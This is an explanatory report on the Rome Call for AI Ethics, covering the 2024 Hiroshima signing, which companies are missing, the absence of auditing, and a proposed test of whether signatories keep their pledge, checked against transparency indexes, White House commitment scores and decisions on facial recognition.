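The Academy organised the *AI Ethics for Peace* meeting in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024 jointly with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate's interfaith commission. All except Religions for Peace Japan had worked together on the 2023 signing.

The organisers chose Hiroshima because of the atomic bombing. The Holy See Press Office said that no other city so bears witness to "the consequences of destructive technology". The foundation had made the same argument in its Mission Report the year before, saying that religious leaders would sign a document about directing today's main technology towards good in a place that had become a symbol of technology used for evil. The Emirati news outlet Aletihad described the meeting in more political terms, as part of the "Hiroshima AI Process" that the G7 governments had begun.

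Speeches filled the first day. Yoshiharu Tomatsu, who chaired Religions for Peace Japan, said AI could help the work of religious groups or "greatly undermine" it. Weisz was more hopeful and thought AI could deepen people's connection to God. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, said the Call had "the spirit needed for global AI governance". Benanti presented the addendum on generative AI. Smith spoke for Microsoft, Dario Gil for IBM and Dave West for Cisco. All three companies had already signed, so they took on no new obligation by attending, though Gil said IBM was renewing its commitment.

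The second day's programme began with testimony from a survivor of the bomb. Participants were then to walk to the Peace Memorial Park and lay wreaths at the cenotaph before the signing, where a member of each religion would make a short statement. Japanese government representatives watched the ceremony.

Francis did not attend but sent a message asking the participants to show the world that they were united in wanting to protect human dignity "in this new era of machines". He also asked them to press for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. He wrote that a machine should never decide to kill a person, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024). The Call mentions AI as a tool for international peace but does not mention weapons, so signing it did not commit the sixteen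 who signed, or the companies, to seeking a ban.

The organisers also presented a separate document, the Hiroshima Appeal. It repeats that people should use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet, and urges the international community to settle conflicts peacefully and end all armed conflict immediately. The Holy See Press Office attributes the appeal to the four organisers. Signing the Call does not commit a company to the appeal's demand for an end to armed conflict, a distinction that would matter to a defence contractor considering the Call.

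### The claim to represent most people on the planet

The closing press release counted eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants, but did not list all eleven religions. The Vatican's version names Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and Bahá'í. Religions for Peace Japan's copy of the Holy See Press Office release omits Zoroastrianism and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Together the two versions name ten religions.

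Both versions of the release then make the much larger claim that the Call's platform is "representative of most people on the planet". They base this on a figure from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, that 85% of people worldwide identify with a religion, and on the statement that leaders from "all major religions" have now signed.

The release's conclusion doesn't follow from Pew's figure, which counts people who identify with a religion and doesn't measure what they think of AI or whether they have heard of the Call. If a bishop signed for a diocese of a million Catholics, then by the release's reasoning the Call would represent a million more people, even though none of them had agreed to it and some might work for companies that ignore all its principles.

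Treating leaders' signatures as commitments by whole religions is also a problem. Islam, Hinduism and Judaism have no single head who could sign for all believers. A rabbi from the Chief Rabbinate of Israel does not speak for Reform Jews in New York, and the head of an Emirati council has no authority over Muslims in Indonesia. A day earlier, the press office itself had made a weaker claim, that the sixteen represented "most of the World Religions". (It may have reached "all major religions" by adding those who signed in 2023.) Welby's signature, given for one church, is a better model for describing what a religious leader can commit.

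Respected figures from very different traditions signed the same six principles, which is decent evidence that the principles do not depend on Catholic belief. But religious leaders mostly do not build AI systems, so their agreement is weak evidence that the people who do will follow the principles.

### Later signatures, and who is missing

After the Hiroshima meeting, the Academy returned to seeking signatures from technology companies. Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones and other devices, joined in June 2025. Paglia, by then president emeritus, said the signing brought the company's sense of responsibility closer to the Call's principles, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, signed at the Academy on 27 October, according to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce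 signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Pegoraro told the company that the point was to put ethics into practice, "not just a matter of stating abstract ethical principles". Niles spoke of "deepening" Salesforce's existing commitment.

The RenAIssance Foundation lists the smaller organisations in the last row of the table in posts on its site, the latest dated 29 January 2026. The Roya Institute also announced its decision to join and connected it with its work on human rights and discrimination.

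Fortune noted in 2020 that Google, Amazon and Facebook (whose owner is now called Meta) had not signed. There is still no sign that any of them has, or that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has. The announcements of signings mention none of the six companies, and no endorser lists one of them as an employer. On 5 December 2026, the news on the RenAIssance Foundation home page included no company signing later than Salesforce's. An unannounced signature by a company like Google is possible but unlikely, since the foundation publicises even a school in Dallas. The foundation's full list of organisations could confirm whether any of the six has signed.

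Christopher Olah's appearance with Pope Leo at the presentation of the encyclical shows contact between Anthropic and the Vatican, but it doesn't commit the company to the Call.

These gaps matter for a pledge about advanced AI because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic develop many of the most capable general-purpose models, on which other companies build their products. Microsoft and IBM develop models too, but the companies that have joined since 2020 are known mainly for networks, chips and business software. A signatory might sell a customer-service agent built on a non-signatory's model. It could tell customers that they are talking to a machine, put a named manager in charge and test the answers for bias. But it couldn't decide what data went into the model, and it might not be able to find out. The signatory can therefore keep its promise only as far as its supplier allows, so a careful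 signatory would write the principles into the supply contract.

A company's absence from the list of signatories is not evidence that it behaves worse than those that signed. The company may have its own standards, or its lawyers may have objected to the word "comply". It is also unclear which companies the Academy has approached.

Italy's government is the only one with an announced signature, which came from a single ministry under a former government. Japan sent representatives to Hiroshima, but accounts of the meeting do not list it as a signatory. FAO is an organisation of states, but its director-general's signature does not bind them. The Call asks for new regulation of high-risk technologies, which only governments can supply, and its signatories barely represent them.

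### Partnerships that are not signatures

In 2026 the Academy and its foundation also made other kinds of agreements. The foundation's memorandum with the University for Peace, a postgraduate institution with a UN mandate, came into force on 1 February 2026 and runs for three years. Andrea Ciucci, then the foundation's secretary general, presented it in Rome on 14 March. It provides for joint teaching, seminars, publications and exchanges of staff and students, and the partners will settle each programme in a separate addendum. Ciucci also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and dialogue between religions, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026). The memorandum does not make the university or the United Nations a signatory of the Rome Call.

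The Academy signed the other memorandum, with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, on 16 November 2026. It is meant to strengthen their cooperation on the ethics of AI, with dialogue between religions at its centre. The two had signed an earlier memorandum in May 2023, as the Lokmat Times' *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life sign MoU* (2023) reported, although the foundation's headline called the 2026 agreement "a new partnership". The earlier one dealt with ethical issues in research and development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Pontifical Academy for Life Sign MoU*. The new one followed talks at the Vatican in June 2026, which Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026) covered. The Forum's leader had already joined the Call in 2023, so the agreement did not add a signatory.

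## How to judge whether signatories keep the Call

### No audit and no stamp of approval

Nobody checks whether a company that signed the Rome Call keeps it. The text and the conditions for joining include no audit, no penalty and no procedure for removing a signatory. The reports that signatories promise are too loosely defined to serve as a check.

In *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech* (2025), Benanti described the Call to the journalist Steffan Heuer as a setting in which religions, states, universities and technology companies define ethics for AI together and then align what they do with it. He said companies might, for example, make engineers take ethics classes. He also said that "we are not giving anyone a stamp of approval" and that the Call "isn't a normative framework".

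Other descriptions are more demanding. The Holy See Press Office wrote in 2024 that signatories "commit to follow" the principles, and Paglia said at the launch that signing would bring costs and an industrial commitment. IBM seems to accept that it made a promise. IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*, a post about the Hiroshima meeting, says the signatories "committed to pursue an ethical approach to AI development". None of this contradicts Benanti, because a company can make a promise and spend money on it without anyone confirming that it kept the promise.

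A signature is stronger evidence that a company follows the principles when companies that ignore them find it harder to sign. In a hypothetical industry of 200 companies, 100 follow the principles and 100 don't. If signing requires almost nothing, all 100 that follow the principles might sign, along with 80 that don't. A signatory then has a 56% chance of following the principles (100 out of 180), hardly better than the 50% for a company picked at random. If an audit deterred all but ten of the companies that don't follow them, the figure would be 91% (100 out of 110). The costs Paglia mentions could have the same effect as an audit, but only if companies that ignore the principles had to bear them too.

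### A test in three steps

An outsider who wants to know what a signature is worth therefore has to do the checking. It takes three steps.

A tester first needs a requirement that a company could fail. "AI must be reliable" is too loose to test, but a tester can try to reproduce a published error rate for a stated use. Anyone can open a bank's chatbot and see whether it tells customers that they are talking to a machine. To test impartiality, the tester has to choose a measure of fairness beforehand, because a hiring tool can pass one measure and fail another.

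The second step is to find evidence from outside the company, such as court records, regulators' findings, government contracts and independent tests. A speech at a signing ceremony doesn't count, but a company's own report does if outsiders can verify its contents.

The third step is to ask whether the company would have acted the same without the Call. It helps to know whether the conduct began before the company signed, what reasons the company gave at the time, and whether similar companies that never signed did the same. An organisation deciding whether to sign needs this step, but a hospital buying software may care only about the first two, because it wants a supplier that behaves well for whatever reason.

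### Microsoft had the same six headings in 2018

The third step is hardest to pass for Microsoft, which published six AI principles of its own in 2018, two years before it signed.

| Rome Call (2020) | Microsoft (2018) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Inclusion | Inclusiveness |
| Responsibility | Accountability |
| Impartiality | Fairness |
| Reliability | Reliability and safety |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and security |

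Every principle in the Rome Call has a counterpart in Microsoft's list. Impartiality differs most in name from its counterpart, fairness, but the Call explains it as a way of "safeguarding fairness and human dignity". Microsoft's list also includes the word safety. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out within days of the launch that these values were already common in corporate programmes, "including Microsoft's own".

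Bias testing at Microsoft is weak evidence that the Call changed the company's conduct, because Microsoft had already promised to be fair. Much better evidence would be a change in its conduct on a part of the Call that goes beyond the six headings, if the change came soon after February 2020 and Microsoft gave the Call as one of its reasons. These parts include the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, the duty to explain a system's purpose, and support for regulating facial recognition.

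Signing the Call has some value even where it overlaps with a company's own principles. A company can easily rewrite those principles, but withdrawing from a pledge made beside the Vatican would attract attention. An employee arguing against a risky sale can also cite the Call in addition to the company's principles. But these benefits come from repeating a promise, and they depend on someone inside or outside the company using it.

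Cisco is hard to judge for the same reason. According to Catholic News Agency, Robbins said the Call's principles "align with Cisco's core belief" that technology must rest on trust.

### Transparency: IBM's score and Microsoft's absence

The best outside evidence on transparency concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four concern the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the developer tested for them; and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then respond to their provisional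 scores.

IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's three editions, against an average of about 41. It disclosed six items that no other company did. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined to in 2025, and the researchers did not score it that year. They quote some companies' excuses for declining, such as a team being too busy, but do not attribute any to a particular company. Refusing to answer leaves customers with less information, but it does not breach the Call's transparency principle, which does not mention outside indexes.

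The index measures how much a developer discloses about its flagship model. It doesn't measure whether someone refused a bank loan can find out why, which is closer to the Call's concern. A developer could earn points for publishing the size of its training data and the energy it used, and still sell a system whose individual decisions nobody can explain.

IBM's score does reasonably well on the first two steps of the test. On the third, the evidence suggests explanations other than the Call. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose more than those selling to consumers, and that companies which write their own reports and engage with the researchers score considerably higher. IBM did both. The next two companies in the ranking, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses, and neither appears among the Call's announced signatories. The timing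 doesn't support crediting the Call either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, lists IBM as one of only two companies whose scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025, but IBM had signed the Call four years before that rise began.

### Keeping promises: the White House commitments

A scorecard exists for the voluntary AI commitments that companies made to the White House, but no one has published a comparable one for the Call. Fifteen companies made the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and research on bias and privacy. As with the Call, nobody set up a way to monitor them.

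Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's public documents up to 31 December 2024 and awarded a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on only 75.6%, and attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

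| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 of 100 | 53.3% |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | 73.3% |
| Salesforce | Not scored | 50.0% |
| Average of companies scored | About 41 | About 53% |

IBM came first in one exercise and about average in the other, partly because it scored zero on protecting model weights. Salesforce and nine others also scored zero, while Microsoft scored 66.7%. A signatory that quotes only its better result misleads people, even though the result is accurate.

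These percentages can understate or overstate what companies do. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protects its models well without disclosing it gets no credit. But they gave points for constructive steps even where a company was also doing something contradictory, and companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the labelling commitment. Salesforce's 50% does not measure the Call's effect, because the company signed ten months after the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Three of the four highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have no announced signature on the Call.

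Researchers could apply this method to the Call fairly easily. They could turn each principle into a few yes-or-no questions, publish the criteria, and have two people score every corporate signatory. The questions would have to differ by type of business, because Qualcomm designs chips and can't explain a loan decision made on another company's software. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future pledges in this way. They also suggest that companies publish a report, for example six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and whether they changed their conduct or would have done the same anyway. The company is best placed to answer that last question, which is the third step of the test.

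### Facial recognition and sales to governments

Facial recognition gives a sharper test, because the Call names it as a high-risk technology and a company either sells it or doesn't. On 8 June 2020, a little over three months after signing, IBM told members of Congress that it had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software. The journalist David Meyer called this the boldest move yet by a large technology company against discriminatory use of the technology in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (2020). However, ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* (2020) cited a report that IBM would keep supporting existing clients.

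The reasons IBM gave suggest that the Call did not prompt its decision. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote about the deaths of George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, and about police reform. In the letter, IBM (2020) welcomed proposals in the Justice in Policing Act, then before Congress, and judged surveillance and racial profiling against its own "principles of trust and transparency". Microsoft said the same week that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law. Amazon, which is not among the Call's announced signatories, paused police use of its own product for a year. Because two signatories and a non-signatory acted alike within days of one another, the more likely cause is something that affected all three, in this case the protests over police violence.

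Later cases concern sales to governments, where keeping a principle is most likely to cost a company money. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Brad Smith said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, citing its terms of service and principles. The decision is consistent with the Call's principle on privacy, but it followed outside reporting, so it supports the value of investigative journalism at least as much as the value of pledges.

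In October 2025, shortly before Salesforce signed the Call, the press reported that the company had pitched its AI to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement as a way to recruit staff faster. None of the six principles forbids selling to an immigration agency, so someone applying the test would want to know whether a sale followed, what the software did, and whether it treated applicants fairly. The Academy could reasonably have asked the same questions before the signing, given its condition that signatories have no policies incompatible with the principles.

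### The charge of ethics washing

Critics suspected from the start that the Call would change little. In March 2020, The Next Web accused it of ethics washing, which means using ethical promises to look responsible, or to put off regulation, without changing conduct. The accusation was part of a wider complaint about vague corporate guidelines. The Next Web acknowledged that the Call encourages new regulation, but objected that it contains no means of bringing it about and no restriction on technologies such as facial recognition. It concluded that trusting signatories to follow principles without legal force would be "an act of blind faith".

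In Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI*, Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, said technology companies need binding, detailed policies that hold them to account, and that "specificity is critical" for dealing with the harms. (The phrase "ethics-washing" in that article comes from the journalist Karen Hao, who had used it the year before about AI guidelines in general.) AI Now wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and to protect whistleblowers. Both measures would help with the second step of the test, since they would produce evidence that a company does not control.

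A writer for Mind Matters (2020), a site that publishes commentary on AI, thought that a call for more regulation signed by IBM and Microsoft might be a sign of "cronyism". The worry is presumably that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals. The Next Web made a similar criticism, that big companies wanted to shape regulation to suit themselves. Both critics would have reason to look at what the signatories lobby for.

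The Call's defenders have two decent replies. One is that people trying to head off regulation would not normally ask for it, as the Call does. Its promoters later became blunter. When Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023, participants jointly declared that voluntary rules were not enough for a technology advancing so fast and so widely, as Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023) reported. Supporters of a voluntary pledge rarely say this at one of its own ceremonies. But asking for regulation in general commits a company to little. It can endorse the idea in Rome and oppose a particular bill in Brussels or Washington, and only its lobbying record would show which position it holds when money is involved.

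The other reply is that the Call brings together people who seldom meet. Few other pledges have brought together a Microsoft president, a rabbi and a sheikh. An Academy spokesperson described the Call to Axios as a "first step toward awareness and engagement" with companies and international institutions, and Smith told the 2023 gathering that AI is "too important to be left to the technologists alone". These meetings are a real benefit and may change what executives think about, but they don't show an outsider whether a product treats people fairly.

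A fair test of whether the charge fits a particular company is whether it can name a decision that the Call changed. Microsoft had said that recommendations from its AI ethics committee led it to cut off "significant sales". If a signatory named such sales and gave the Call as a reason, it would show that the Call had affected its conduct and cost it money. A signatory that has publicised its signature for years but can't name one decision that the Call changed deserves the suspicion, even if its conduct is otherwise good.

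### Leo XIV on the missing institutions

On 30 October 2026 the Academy and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, held a meeting at the Vatican on the future of AI. Members of the Vatican's AI commission met scientists including Stuart Russell, of the University of California at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the institute. The guests were much less accommodating towards the industry than those at a typical signing. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes Russell as saying that the leading developers aim to produce superhuman machines and admit "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed. Russell wanted the developers to change course.

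Pope Leo XIV told the participants that day that people recognise the direction they should take but are not doing enough to move along it (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Italian text). He said that the future of AI depends on human choices, including the choice to refuse some applications. He described machines as tools and opposed giving them legal personhood, which could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". He also said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force need effective human control, and Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reports that he mentioned target lists and border databases here. He added that the benefits of AI should reach those most in need.

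The pope's fifth point, which he called perhaps the most urgent, is directly relevant to the Call. He said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that there is a lack of institutions, especially international ones, able to put them into practice. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) quotes him asking for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". People should be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI, and those harmed by AI should have a remedy.

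The Call supplies principles, which Leo said the world already has. Its six principles are close to those Microsoft had written down by 2018. Leo asked for a shared standard, independent oversight and accountability, and more signatures would not produce any of these. A shared standard would set an agreed measure for each principle, such as which test of fairness a hiring tool must pass. Independent oversight would require a reviewer with access to the product and no stake in the result. Accountability would mean that a rejected applicant could complain to someone with the power to correct the decision.

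The Academy is poorly placed to be that reviewer because it recruits the signatories, and Paglia said in 2020 that the partnership with the technology companies grew out of his friendships with their leaders, according to The Next Web. Leo was asking for international institutions, which would have to come mostly from governments. In the meantime, a signatory can do some of this alone by publishing the measure it uses for each principle, paying an outside auditor who is free to publish an unfavourable result, and naming an office where people can contest a decision.
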